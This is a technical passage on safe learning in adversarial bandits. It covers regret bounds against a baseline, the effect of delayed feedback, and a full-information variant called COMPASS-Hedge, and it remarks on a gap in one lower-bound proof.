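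In rock-paper-scissors, the natural safe baseline plays each move a third of the time and cannot lose on average. The learner can keep nearly all of this protection and still exploit an opponent who plays rock too often. If the safe baseline in another game never uses certain moves, the learner can leave them out and apply the algorithm to the rest. Its regret is then measured only relative to strategies that use the remaining moves.

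The upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of 1/√δ until *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) reduced the upper bound to Õ(√(T/δ)), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With a uniform baseline, this becomes Õ(√(KT)), the usual rate for adversarial bandits, so baseline safety increases regret by at most logarithmic factors in that case.

Hu and colleagues also allow observations to arrive late, as when a patient's outcome becomes known only after weeks. Let D be the sum of all delays. Late observations may hide how far behind the baseline is, so the algorithm waits for stronger evidence before it moves away from the baseline. Its regret is

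Õ( √(T/δ) + √(D/δ) ),

and its loss against the baseline is O(1 + log D). If each of a million outcomes arrives 100 rounds late, D is 100 million, and the second term is ten times the first.

They state a lower bound of the same order for some sequences of delays, up to logarithms and smaller terms. Their proof groups rounds into batches, and the learner sees a batch's outcomes only at the end of that batch. The lemma for batches gives a bound of order √(V/(δL₁)), where V is the sum of the squared batch lengths and L₁ is the length of the longest batch. Since V/L₁ cannot exceed the number of rounds T, this bound is at most of order √(T/δ), so the lemma does not by itself establish the delay term when D is much larger than T.

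The factor 1/√δ depends on the learner seeing only the reward of its own action. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies the version in which the learner sees the rewards of all actions after each round, as an investor sees the returns of all stocks. Its algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, has regret of order √(T log K) · log²T and loses only O(log²T) against the baseline. This holds even if the baseline always plays the same action, because the learner can discover that another action is better without playing it.
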